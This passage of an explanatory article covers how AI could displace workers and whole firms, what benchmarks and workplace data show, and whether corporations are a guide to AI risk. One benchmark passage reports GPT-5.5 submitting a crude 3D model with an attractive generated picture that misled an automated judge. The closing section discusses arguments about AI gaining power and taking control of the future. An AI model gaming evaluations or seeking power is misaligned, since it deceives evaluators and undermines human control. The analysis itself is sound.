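Most people in these examples keep their jobs because the outside option is low. To study how people lose their jobs, Imas and colleagues raise the outside option to 1, the cost of an AI copy. Both coordinators are then out of work from the start, so the analysis focuses on the twelve specialists.

In the gradual case, AI coordination stays at 0.96 while AI skill rises from 3 to 3.4. At a skill of 3, a firm of 11 in the niche market employs 4.6 specialists alongside AI (the model allows fractions of a person). At 3.15 it employs 2.4, and at about 3.3 it employs none but stays in business.

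"Gradual" here means without a jump, not necessarily slow, since a 10% rise in skill removes every remaining job. The example also starts after AI has driven human-only firms out of the niche market, so more than seven of the twelve specialists have already gone.

Comparing the AI with individual workers correctly predicts that jobs disappear as the AI's scores rise, but it doesn't explain why the last job disappears at 3.3. By then the AI has long been more competent than any specialist working alone, at 1.8, but is still well below a balanced human team, at 5. The AI-only firm wins because its better coordination makes up for its lower competence.

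In the sudden case, AI skill stays at 4 while AI coordination rises from 0.80. All twelve specialists start out employed, and near the threshold they work in two human-only firms that produce 13.8 units per person. At a coordination of 0.80, an AI-only firm of the best size produces 12.2 units per copy, so it can't undercut the human firms. At the threshold, about 0.852, it also produces 13.8. Above that, AI-only firms are cheaper, both human firms close, and specialist employment falls from twelve to zero.

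Comparing the AI with individual people misleads in two ways here. When AI coordination is 0.80, the AI is already more than twice as competent as any person alone, so the comparison predicts job losses that don't happen. When all twelve people do lose their jobs, the AI's skill hasn't changed, so a benchmark of individual skills would show nothing new. The AI-only firms win even though they are less competent than a balanced human team and less well coordinated than the two human coordinators. Employment figures would give no warning either, but wages would give a little, since they fall from 1.14 to 1 as the threshold approaches.

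Jobs may disappear gradually or suddenly, depending on whether people and AI are more productive together or apart. For an economy with one type of person, Imas and colleagues prove that employment changes smoothly if a mixed firm always produces more per worker than the same people and AI would in separate firms. If separate firms always produce more, people keep their jobs until AI-only firms become cheaper, then lose them all at once. Mixed firms are favoured when people and AI have complementary skills, but a large gap in coordination favours separate firms because members who coordinate badly hold back a large firm. As AI coordination improves, an economy can move from the gradual pattern to the sudden one, so employment could fall slowly at first and then collapse.

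### Adding coordination to an individual comparison

Imas and colleagues also derive a condition that shows how much an individual comparison leaves out. It applies to a version of the model with one type of person, in which workers divide their time among tasks and mixed firms are more productive than separate ones. Nobody has a job if

$$\max_d \frac{y_d^H}{y_d^M} + (y_*^H - y_*^M)\ln(1+m^*) \le \frac{\underline{w}}{r}$$

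The first term compares individuals by dividing human productivity by AI productivity for the task $d$ at which people do relatively best. The next term is the human advantage in coordination, which counts for more when the best size of an AI-only firm, $m^*$, is larger. The right side is the outside option divided by the cost of an AI copy.

In the paper's example, AI is twice as productive as people at every task, so the individual comparison gives 0.5. People's outside option is 0.6 of the cost of an AI copy. Since 0.5 is less than 0.6, people would already be out of work if only skill and cost mattered. But human coordination is 0.95, while AI coordination starts at 0.80. With a best size of 1.5 copies, that gap adds 0.15 × ln 2.5, or about 0.14, which raises the total to 0.64, so people keep their jobs. By the same formula, they would lose the last of those jobs when AI coordination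 reached about 0.88, which is still below the human level of 0.95.

If coordination had no effect on output, so that ten workers always produced ten times as much as one, the middle term would vanish. The boundaries between firms wouldn't matter, and economists could predict displacement by comparing people and AI task by task, as most models of automation do. A comparison with individual workers that includes costs is therefore right for work people do independently, such as translating separate documents, but it becomes less reliable as the work depends more on colleagues.

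### How much depends on the assumptions?

Imas and colleagues chose the numbers for illustration, and the threshold of 0.852 has no meaning outside the example. It is also sensitive to the AI's skill. With a skill of 4.5 instead of 4, AI-only firms would overtake the human firms at a coordination of about 0.80, and with 3.5, at about 0.90. A forecaster who measured coordination perfectly but was slightly wrong about skill could still be wrong about when AI-only firms would overtake human ones.

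The fall from twelve jobs to none is abrupt partly because the two human firms are identical. If human firms instead ranged from 10% less productive to 10% more productive than those in the example, the weakest would close when AI coordination reached about 0.81 and the strongest at about 0.89. Employment would then fall steeply over that range instead of all at once, though workers at each firm would still lose their jobs suddenly.

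The model also does not predict how quickly the transition would happen, because it compares economies with different AIs and leaves out the time firms need to sign contracts, win customers and get through regulation. If AI coordination rose from 0.81 to 0.89 in a year, the transition could look like a crash, but most people might not call it sudden if the rise took twenty years.

Another simplification is that there is only one type of AI, which gives people an advantage they might not keep. A developer could train one AI to match the coder's scores and another to match the writer's, and a balanced team of the two would be as competent as the human team. How much people's varied skills protected them from replacement would then depend mostly on what they cost and how well they coordinated.

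The model assumes competitive markets, which is hardest to believe where it gives its most dramatic result. Firms in the model take prices as given, and a rival can replace a whole industry if it leaves nobody worse off. A giant firm that supplied an entire market might instead raise its prices or block its rivals. Even without a giant firm, AI could weaken competition. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes experiments in which independent pricing agents learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and cites real-world evidence from petrol stations in Germany. Higher prices could keep less efficient human firms in business for longer, at their customers' expense. Imas and colleagues expect that regulation, competition between AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts would probably stop any one firm from growing without limit.

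The biggest simplification is to treat coordination as a single number. That number combines communication, shared norms and incentives, and an AI's score stays the same whatever the work and whoever its colleagues are. Experiments suggest this is wrong. In Kim and colleagues' study, centralized teams of agents did much better than a single agent at financial analysis and much worse at planning in Minecraft. If coordination varies this much by task, AI might become supercooperative in one industry many years before another, and human firms would fail one industry at a time.

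Representing coordination as a single number at least allows a rough comparison with evidence. In the model, that number is the exponent that governs how output grows in a very large firm, so Imas and colleagues can treat Toby Ord's estimates of 0.48 to 0.68 as measurements of it. With those values, the formula gives a best size of 2.4 to 4.5 agents for an AI-only firm, compared with 6 for the human specialists. This calculation combines real measurements with an invented constant, but the measurements are well below 1.

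Finally, the model holds the outside option fixed however many people lose their jobs. By the time the human firms close, the specialists' wage has already fallen to 1, the same as their outside option, so in the model they lose nothing from the closures. If many real firms closed together, their former staff would compete for the same remaining jobs, making their outside options worse. Sudden displacement could therefore do much more harm than the model shows.

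### What if AI never forms its own organizations?

Other economists reach different conclusions because they expect AI to do different things inside firms. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) builds on Garicano's theory of hierarchy, in which workers pass the problems they can't solve to more knowledgeable colleagues. A person's knowledge is the share of problems they can solve. If answering a request for help takes half as long as doing a job, an expert can support four workers who solve half of their problems, or ten who solve 80%.

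The model then adds AI agents that all have the same level of knowledge. A "basic" AI, which knows as much as a typical worker, takes over routine work and pushes some people into solving harder problems. This benefits the most knowledgeable people and harms many of those who know less. An "advanced" AI, which knows as much as an expert, pushes some experts back into routine work, but the least knowledgeable people gain because they get cheap help. In both cases, someone who knows exactly as much as the AI loses.

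AI's effects also depend on its autonomy. If AI can only give advice, the least knowledgeable people benefit most, because it helps them without competing for their work. If it can also do the work, total output is higher, but the most knowledgeable people get more of the benefit.

In this theory, no firm uses AI as both worker and expert, because an AI expert couldn't solve any problem that an identical AI worker couldn't. A hierarchy of AI agents would therefore be pointless, and AI firms could never become more productive by growing. These results follow from the assumption that colleagues can contribute only knowledge. In Imas and colleagues' model, agents also gain from dividing up the work, so even identical copies have a reason to form a firm.

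Ide and Talamàs also rule out unemployment by assuming that there are more opportunities to produce something than people and AI can pursue. When they drop this assumption and make computing power so plentiful that opportunities run out, everyone who knows less than the AI loses their job. We would predict the same outcome by simply comparing AI with individual people. But their theory has one kind of knowledge, no AI organizations and almost unlimited AI labour, the conditions that most favour such a comparison.

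Yet comparing test scores can mislead even without AI organizations. *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024) studies AI that tries each problem first and passes its failures to a person. Suppose a person receives 100 such problems and can solve 40. The AI then improves and solves 10 of those 40, along with 50 of the 60 that neither could solve before. Only 40 problems are left, and the person can solve 30 of them. The person's success rate has risen from 40% to 75%, so an hour of their time is worth more as long as there are enough AI agents to supply the problems. Wages could therefore rise even though the AI has caught up with people.

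Improving AI helps the people who work with it only if they can't fully combine their knowledge with the AI's. If they could, they would already have been solving, with the AI's help, every problem that the improved AI can now solve alone, and their wages would fall. This result covers only the effect on people who work with AI, and a rival firm that employs nobody could still outcompete theirs.

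### Could AI make firms smaller?

Imas and colleagues focus on the cost of coordinating people and AI inside a firm. AI could also make it cheaper to deal with other firms, which by Coase's argument should make firms smaller. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect AI agents to find suppliers, compare offers, negotiate and check that contracts are kept, at very low cost. Companies might then buy services they used to produce themselves. If enough companies did this, the result could be an economy of small firms and freelancers whose agents make deals with one another.

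In such an economy, comparing AI with individuals would be more useful, because many people would sell their own services and compete directly with AI offering the same ones. But Shahidi and colleagues warn that easier transactions can also cause problems. If everyone can send hundreds of tailored job applications, employers get too many to read and may find it harder to pick the right person. Companies may also make their prices harder to compare, and companies that control the leading models could gain market power. Shahidi and colleagues set superintelligence aside, so they don't test whether small firms could survive against a supercooperative AI.

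When the two effects occur together, the size of firms depends on which costs fall further. *The Headless Firm* (2026) predicts that the outcome will differ between industries, depending on how quickly knowledge goes out of date. A large firm has to keep rewriting its internal systems to keep up, and the cost grows faster than the firm does. An outside specialist can spread the cost of retraining and testing AI over many clients. Fast-changing fields should therefore favour small firms, while AI could make much larger hierarchies possible in fields that change more slowly.

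### Sudden changes without AI firms

Jobs could also disappear suddenly inside firms that people continue to run. In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026) argue that a cost-minimizing organization should switch a task from people to AI when AI costs less after allowing for risk. The risks of using people include mistakes, absence and staff turnover, while those of using AI include unreliable output, breaches of rules and damage to the organization's reputation.

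Suppose a person costs $110 per case, including $10 for risk. An AI costs $10 per case to run and $50 per case for risk, plus $1 million to develop. With 10,000 cases, development adds $100 to each, so the AI costs $160 per case and the person keeps the work. With 50,000 cases, development adds only $20, so the AI costs $80 and takes over the work. The AI becomes cheaper above 20,000 cases. Because the cheaper option gets the whole task, a small change in cost or risk can move all of it from people to AI, even if the AI's skill stays the same.

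Under the rule, comparing an AI's ability with that of a person or an organization isn't enough to tell whether it is worth using. An AI that matches the best employee may still be too risky to use, while a mediocre one may be worth using if it handles enough cases. Banerjee and colleagues find that, under further conditions, AI can also reduce the number of management layers, with middle managers especially exposed.

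But they look at one task at a time and take the number of cases as given. They don't model how wages respond, whether the firm grows or what happens to employment across the economy. Most jobs also combine many tasks, which would reach their switching points at different times, so a series of sudden switches could add up to a gradual loss of jobs. And where a job consists mainly of one task, a company could dismiss a whole department even without competition from AI-only firms. A sudden fall in employment alone would therefore not show that AI had replaced human organizations. Economists would also need to know whether the employers had closed or were still in business with fewer staff.

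## What do benchmarks and workplace data show about displacement?

In theory, whether AI replaces individual workers or whole firms depends on both its skill and its ability to coordinate, but nearly all the evidence so far is about skill. Benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, usually give a model everything it needs for one task and grade the result. AI now matches professionals on some benchmarks, but its measured effects on finished output and hiring are much smaller than one would expect from those results. This may be partly because the tests leave out the difficulties of working in an organization.

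### Technical and organizational difficulty

Barres and colleagues illustrate those difficulties with a small human resources task. After two companies merge, an employee has to work out the dates from which the company counts some of its staff's years of service. The calculation may be trivial, but the right answer could depend on a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees. Some of these sources may conflict, some of the information may be confidential, and with a deadline, it matters whom the employee asks first.

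Most of the difficulty here is organizational rather than technical. Technical difficulty is what remains once someone has supplied the goal, the materials and the authority to act. Solving a hard engineering problem from a complete specification, for example, is only technically difficult. Giving a patient a routine dose of medicine is technically simple, but the nurse has to wait for a physician to order it and a pharmacist to check it.

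Barres and colleagues identify six dimensions of organizational work. The table shows how each one applies to the merger and how many of the 522 benchmarks they surveyed include it.

| Dimension | How it could arise in the merger | Benchmarks that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Task interdependence | Payroll can't calculate pensions until it has the dates | 19 |
| Information structure | The handbook and the merger agreement give different rules | 66 |
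| Authority structure | Only the head of benefits may decide which rule applies | 27 |
| Temporal structure | The consultant needs a week to reply, and the deadline is in five days | 34 |
| Incentive structure | Staff gain from earlier dates, while the company saves money with later ones | 44 |
| Environmental dynamism | Lawyers amend the merger agreement halfway through the work | 45 |

### A survey of 522 benchmarks

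The survey covers the benchmarks that get the most attention. Barres and colleagues took 106 from two public indices, 321 from papers that leading AI conferences chose for awards or prominent presentations, and 166 that at least two of five large AI companies report when they release their main models. Removing duplicates left 522. Claude Opus 5.5 then read the paper describing each benchmark and coded the benchmark for the six dimensions. The model had to support every positive answer with a quotation, and the researchers discarded answers whose quotation they couldn't find in the paper.

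A benchmark counted as including a dimension only if its developers described that dimension as part of the tasks, the environment or the grading. By that standard, 118 benchmarks (23%) include at least one dimension, and about half of those include only one. 60% of the papers mention at least one dimension, so developers are clearly aware of the subject. But only 16% report a separate result for one, so readers can't tell from a low score on the others whether the AI lacked the skill or failed to get an approval.

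The benchmarks that include organizational conditions tend to use the simplest versions. For example, an agent may have to reconcile two documents that disagree, but only four benchmarks make it depend on knowledge held by colleagues. The benchmarks often represent authority as a written policy, whereas an employee in a real firm may have to work out who is entitled to decide.

Only 1 of the 49 benchmarks published before 2023 included an organizational dimension, compared with 42 of the 129 published between January and October 2026. Part of the increase comes from how the indices select benchmarks, since their recent versions favour tests of agents.

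Claude coded papers rather than the tasks themselves, so the survey could miss an approval step that isn't described in a paper. When Claude coded 40 of the benchmarks again, 94% of its answers about inclusion were the same, which shows consistency but not accuracy. Two of the four authors work for Mercor, a company that builds benchmarks and could profit from demand for new kinds. Still, the main finding is plausible, because a test in which other people can change the situation is harder to run fairly than one in which the AI works alone.

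### Tests that come closest to whole jobs

GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, has 1,320 tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations. An expert in the field sees two unlabelled pieces of work, one by the AI and one by a human professional, and ranks them, as the research group Epoch AI explains. The human standard is therefore one professional's work on one task, which takes about seven hours on average. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro won or tied 74% of these comparisons, according to Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

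Newer models now lead a related ranking, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1*. Claude Opus 5.5 is first with 1,866 points and the next model has 1,857, which means Opus 5.5 should win about 51% of comparisons between the two. The ranking compares models only with each other, so it doesn't show how often either would beat a person.

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, is a harder test. Its 240 projects come from freelancers on the website Upwork and include animations, floor plans and product designs. The projects took the freelancers 29 hours on average, although half took less than 12. Human reviewers compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a "reasonable client" would accept the AI's work as at least as good, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

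When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. A year later, the Scale Labs leaderboard listed Claude Opus 5.5 first at 21.25% and GPT-6 Astra second at 20.83%, a difference of one project. Some of the rise came from better testing conditions, since the first agents had an hour per project and later ones had up to 24 hours and professional software. The extra time can't explain the whole rise, because Claude Opus 4.5 also had more time and scored only about 4%.

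Later agents also had help from a second agent, which criticized each piece of work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that this improved results, because agents tend to overrate their own work. Part of the score is therefore due to a very small AI organization, even though the comparison is with one freelancer.

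AI has been less reliable as a judge of finished projects. The Center for AI Safety adjusted an automated judge to agree with people about older AI models' projects, then tried it on projects from two newer models. The automated judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted a crude 3D model along with an attractive picture of a bathroom made by an image generator, so a judge had to open the 3D model to see that it was crude.

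Two other tests focus on work that continues beyond a single deliverable. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has 122 public tasks based on long professional workflows. Graders check for verifiable outcomes rather than comparing agents with a person's performance, and the best agent, Gemini 4 Carbon, passes 45.9% of the tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's overall index of AI capabilities, on tasks from Epoch's own office. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

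| Test | Standard | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | One professional's work on the same task | 74% wins or ties (February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | One freelancer's paid work | 21% of projects (October 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam | Outcomes that graders can verify | 46% of tasks (autumn 2026) |
| Epoch AI's office tasks | What Epoch expects of an employee | No model met it (November 2026) |

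None of these comparisons is with a firm. TheAgentCompany comes closer by setting its tasks in a simulated software company, where an agent has to get information from simulated colleagues and sometimes negotiate with them. Its developers found in 2024 that agents did badly on tasks that depended on the company's chat system, and suggested that the models lacked communication skills. But they graded the agents on completing set steps and did not compare them with human employees.

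In Vending-Bench 2, one agent runs a simulated vending-machine business and deals with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. Its score depends on how much money it makes. Barres and colleagues point out that the agent has no coworkers, managers or approvals to deal with, so the benchmark tests running a business without working in an organization. Anthropic ran a similar test with real goods in 2025, when Claude managed a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month and lost money. Models have improved a lot since then, but even a profitable shop would show only that AI can do the work of one shopkeeper.

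### What happens inside firms that use AI

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a target of doubling the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) they completed each month, within a year and with AI's help. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the results using 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company did not limit the use of AI tools, so its gains were probably larger than most firms could expect.

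It reached the target in the tenth month. The average developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, an increase by a factor of 2.09. But output also rose somewhat among people who weren't using AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to coworkers whose AI use didn't change in the same months. This gave their main estimate, an increase by a factor of 1.46. Even that figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two stricter methods put the average gain at about 14% and 18%. Neither result was statistically significant at the usual 5% level, though He and colleagues think these methods understate gains that grow with use.

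The extra code created more work for reviewers. The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by automating reviews. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of pull requests that people commented on also fell, from 39% to 21%. Reassuringly, developers didn't have to undo changes more often than before, but that measure is crude and could miss code that works now and will be hard to maintain later.

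These figures show no sign that the company needed fewer developers. Total output rose 3.1-fold while output per developer roughly doubled, so about one and a half times as many people must have been submitting code. Some may have been managers or other staff who had rarely done so before. With each developer producing 1.46 times as much, a company that wanted no more code than before could have managed with about a third fewer developers. The same improvement in individual output can therefore lead to growth at one firm and layoffs at another, depending on how much more each can sell.

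An increase in code does not necessarily bring an equal increase in finished software either. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted AI with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Using all the available AI tools raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%, but it raised the number of projects developers worked on by only 50% and the number of releases (finished versions for others to use) by 30%.

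Demirer and colleagues explain this with weak links. Before releasing a program, somebody has to review the code, combine it with other work and decide that it is ready, and people still do much of this. In their model, the output of one stage combines with human effort at the next. Their estimate of how easily one can replace the other, an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, means that replacement is difficult. If the two inputs count equally, a simplified version of one stage is

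$$Y = \left(\frac{A^{-3}+H^{-3}}{2}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where $A$ is the code that AI helps to write, $H$ is the human effort that goes into reviewing and releasing it, and $Y$ is finished software. All three start at 1. Doubling the code raises finished software by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%. To double the finished software, the company would have to double the human effort too, or get AI to do some of it.

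Even the extra releases may not have reached many users. Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps and browser extensions across four marketplaces, but no increase in total use during the first three months after launch. The new products may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The data don't cover software that companies build for internal use, where much of the benefit could be.

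A team could also lose some of its early productivity gains as its members adapt to AI. *AI: Not Always a Team Player*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes a computer simulation of this by Edward Anderson of the University of Texas and two colleagues. In a typical run, AI made a simulated team 12.5 times as productive at first, but the team's productivity began to fall after six months. Three years later, it was about three times as productive as at the start. Its members had specialized so much that they communicated less and lost their shared understanding of the project.

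These numbers follow from the simulation's assumptions, so they show how a decline could happen, not how likely it is. At the real company, the estimated gain was 1.32-fold three months after a developer adopted AI, 1.27-fold after six and 1.41-fold after nine, with no sign of a collapse. But He and colleagues counted each person's pull requests, which could keep rising while the team's shared understanding got worse. The fall in written review comments could be an early sign of this, though reviewers may have had less to correct.

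### Effects on hiring

Job postings have tended to grow more slowly at companies more exposed to AI agents. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) combines 34.8 million US job postings by public companies with data on how much people use AI agents. It measures a company's exposure by how closely its share price moves with weekly use of agents. Companies with exposure one standard deviation higher had 2.11% lower growth in job postings over the next six months and 3.20% lower growth over nine months. The six-month difference was 4.73% after the September 2025 release of Claude Code 2.0, an improved coding agent.

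Postings fell mainly for non-senior jobs. Exposure to AI use in general had no significant effect once the study accounted for agents, which suggests that AI affects hiring more when it can carry out work than when it only answers questions. But share prices reflect what investors expect, and companies may also cut hiring because they expect AI to improve. Fewer postings also don't necessarily mean fewer employees, since staff may be leaving less often.

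Comparing AI with individual people should suit freelancing, since clients buy separate projects. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand had shifted between types of freelance work and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. Both companies have a commercial interest in that conclusion. The study also doesn't show that the freelancers who lost work got the new projects.

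### Why are the effects smaller than the test scores suggest?

Weak tests explain part of the gap. In February 2026, the best score on GDPval was 74%, while the best on the Remote Labor Index was about 4%. Organizational difficulty can't explain that difference, because neither test includes any of the six dimensions. In both, the AI worked alone from a complete brief. In the first round of the Remote Labor Index, reviewers most often rejected projects because the work was amateurish or incomplete, faults that would also lose a freelancer the client.

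The two tests differ in content as well as difficulty. GDPval mostly involves research and writing, while the index favours visual work, at which AI models have been weaker. So a high GDPval score may be accurate for the tasks it covers but provide little evidence about most digital jobs. Brand and Burnham expect that even if AI scored almost perfectly on such tests, it would not have taken over the whole job, and people would spend more time planning, delegating and checking.

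Tasks that take people longer aren't necessarily harder for AI. On METR's mostly software tasks, agents succeed less often as the time a person would need increases, but the Center for AI Safety found no such decline on the Remote Labor Index. Current agents can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet fail to transcribe a piece of music that a professional could transcribe quickly. Ranking freelance jobs by how long they take would therefore give the wrong order of displacement.

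Slow adoption explains a different part. The software company in He and colleagues' study took ten months to reach a clear target, even with unlimited access to AI. Its spending on one AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in the nine months to April 2026. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output after adopting AI, while light users gained nothing. If most workers are still light users, average effects should be small even where AI is very capable. However, the most productive developers may have chosen to use AI more, so others might not triple their output by using it as heavily.

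Slow adoption can't explain why commits rose by 180% and releases by only 30%, because Demirer and colleagues measured both among people who had already adopted AI. Something later in the process held releases back. The cause could be organizational, such as waiting for a colleague's approval, but a developer who works alone also has to test a program and decide when it is ready. If AI is worse at those tasks than at writing code, the bottleneck is technical, and a better model could remove it without any change in how people work together.

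The software company provides clearer evidence of an organizational bottleneck, because reviewers there had to approve other people's work and couldn't keep up. The gain from AI was also about 44% in code collections created since 2022 and only 12% in older ones. This difference would fit the organizational explanation, because old code often depends on knowledge that only long-serving colleagues have. But the newer collections also used more modern technology, which AI may handle better. The company partly solved its review problem by having AI do the reviewing, so an organizational bottleneck doesn't have to last.

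Demirer told MIT Sloan that AI could resolve bottlenecks as long as they did not depend on "technical or institutional knowledge". That exception is important because many of the hard parts of the merger example are institutional knowledge. The customer-service test τ²-bench, which Victor Barres helped create, gives some idea of how much depending on another person can lower an AI agent's success rate. When an agent had to guide a simulated customer instead of doing everything itself, its success rate fell by 18% with GPT-4.1 and by 25% with o4-mini. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may show a smaller drop.

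On this evidence, the three explanations apply to different gaps. Weak tests best explain why AI systems get high scores but have their freelance projects rejected, and slow adoption best explains the small effect on the economy as a whole. Bottlenecks best explain the gap between code written and software released, but we don't yet know how many of them are organizational.

### What data would separate the explanations?

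Researchers could measure organizational difficulty by giving AI the same technical task in two forms. In one version of the merger case, it would receive the employment records and the correct rule. In the other, it would have to learn the rule from colleagues and get permission to apply it. People would need to do both versions too, because they would also find the second harder. Organizational difficulty would be a good explanation for why people still had the job if AI's success fell from 95% to 50% while people's fell from 95% to 85%, but not if both fell to 85%.

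Economists could test for slow adoption by following firms that keep using the same model for a year or two. If inexperience is the problem, finished output should catch up with individual output as staff learn to use the tool. If approvals are the problem, the gap should remain until the firm changes who has to approve what. A large company could test this directly by randomly assigning teams to work with or without AI, and under the current approval rules or with fewer approvals. The teams without AI are needed because cutting approvals might speed up any team.

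Evaluators could identify weak tests more easily by giving AI a random sample of a firm's real tasks, including the dull and badly described ones, with all the information it needed. Managers could then judge the work without knowing whether a person or AI had done it. If AI still failed most of the tasks, slow adoption and organizational difficulty would not explain the failures. Epoch's test on its own office work is a step towards this, though one research group's tasks can't represent those of a hospital or a factory.

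Measuring displacement requires data on people and firms, not just tasks. Payroll records would show whether companies that post fewer jobs employ fewer people, and what happens to those who leave. Records of new businesses matter just as much, because in Imas and colleagues' model the sudden losses come from competitors staffed by AI. Such a competitor might first appear as a small private company with high revenue and few employees. A study of public companies' job postings would not include it, and would detect its effects only after its larger rivals began hiring less.

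## Does our experience with corporations tell us how dangerous AI would be?

There are no records of catastrophes from superhuman AI, so many writers reason from corporations and governments. These organizations already do things that no individual can, and their aims often differ from the public's. Some writers conclude that people could live with superhuman AI, and others that superhuman actors are already doing great harm. In *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*, Robert Miles describes another group, who hope that society's methods of controlling companies will help it control AI.

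### The case for reassurance

The reassuring argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Corporations and states can already do far more than any individual.
2. Their aims often differ from the public's.
3. Humanity has survived them and has partly governed them, through laws, courts, elections and competition.
4. Therefore, AI that surpasses individuals and has somewhat different aims need not be catastrophic.

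The conclusion follows only if AI resembles corporations in whatever has let us survive them. Katja Grace avoided this weakness in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), where "x-risk" means existential risk, such as human extinction. She took the usual case for AI catastrophe and replaced AI with corporations. In this version, companies pursue goals because it is profitable. Nobody knows how to give them exactly humanity's goals, and a company that cared only about revenue might serve its customers well until it was powerful enough to harm society openly. Because companies are more capable than individuals, they would gradually gain power and take control of the future.

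Grace accepts that companies cause real problems, but few people expect them to end humanity. If the argument for AI catastrophe also implies that companies will end humanity, which hardly anyone believes, it must be missing a step. Someone might answer that companies are safer because they consist of people, or because they aren't clever or coherent enough to take over. Grace argues that the case for AI catastrophe then has to mention those differences. Her objection requires people who see a difference between AI and corporations to say what it is, but it doesn't require the two to be alike. It can expose a gap in the argument for catastrophe but can't show that AI is safe.

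Grace also thinks that comparing AI with one person makes it look too powerful. A genius in the Stone Age might spend all day fetching a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean because of other people's knowledge, trade and institutions. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. We shouldn't expect an AI slightly smarter than the smartest person to invent better weapons than a whole society can.

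This is a good reason not to expect one such AI to take over the world, but it is a weaker reason when a developer can run a million copies. Grace accepts that many AI systems together could achieve much more, and she guesses that AI will be better than people at absorbing knowledge and coordinating. Experiments on teams of AI agents have so far given little support to her guess about coordination. She adds that an AI's influence would depend on whether people employed it and listened to it, and on who kept the money it earned. She considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern but doesn't see why anyone would think it overwhelmingly likely.

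### The record of governments

The most powerful human organizations are governments, and their record is worse than that of companies. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace, points out that governments have built large nuclear arsenals and apparently come close to using them several times. Some have also seized great power and brought disaster on many people. Companies may look safer partly because governments would never let them own nuclear weapons. The reply concludes that it is unclear whether the record of governments supports or undermines the case for AI risk.

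Survival is also weak evidence about rare disasters. If nuclear-armed states had a 1% chance each year of starting a war that ended civilization, humanity would still have had about a 45% chance of surviving the past 80 years. Most people would consider that annual risk intolerable, yet our history would look the same as if the risk had been close to zero.

### The case for alarm

Critics of big business use the same comparison to argue that the danger has already arrived. *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* (Quiet Babylon, 2013) suggests that for a long time the pursuit of profit was close, but never identical, to what was good for people. In its account, companies grew by inventing products and improving their customers' lives, until some had enough power to reshape the world to suit themselves. The science fiction writer Charles Stross compared corporations to "slow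 AIs" in a talk described by Boing Boing (2017). In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), Ted Chiang, also a science fiction writer, argued that technology billionaires imagine superintelligence as ruthless because they are ruthless in business.

There is some historical evidence that organizations sometimes drift far from their original purpose. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay written with extensive help from AI, describes how the British East India Company began as a trading firm and ended up ruling large parts of India, with its own army, taxes and laws. The essay also presents the US Department of Homeland Security as an agency that kept widening its powers, but that example is weaker because Congress gave the department immigration enforcement, transport security and disaster response at its creation. Because the essay collects cases that went badly,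 it can't show how often organizations drift this way.

Scott Alexander replied to Chiang in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agreed that companies and superintelligent AI would be alike in some ways. For example, Facebook's staff know that people value time with friends offline, but the company has little incentive to act on this. He objected to using the likeness as evidence that fears about AI are absurd. He noted that the resemblance between fusion power plants and stars doesn't prove that nobody will ever build a fusion plant.

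Several commenters thought Alexander had missed the point, because Chiang was criticizing capitalism rather than claiming that AI was safe. Their defence makes Chiang's argument more reasonable but useless as reassurance about AI. If companies do harm by pursuing a narrow goal, an AI that pursued one could too, and such a company may well build it.

In his Arbital entry, Yudkowsky criticizes two uses of the comparison between superintelligence and corporations. He argues that people who infer that superintelligence would be no more dangerous than a company are assuming that a danger is harmless because it has a precedent. He says those who call corporations "the real danger" are changing the subject unless they first show that superintelligence is harmless or very unlikely.

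### Speed, strategy and self-improvement

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence, based on speed, the combined power of a group, and quality of thought. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* places corporations closest to the second, collective kind, but only in a limited sense, because Bostrom meant systems much more powerful than any human group today.

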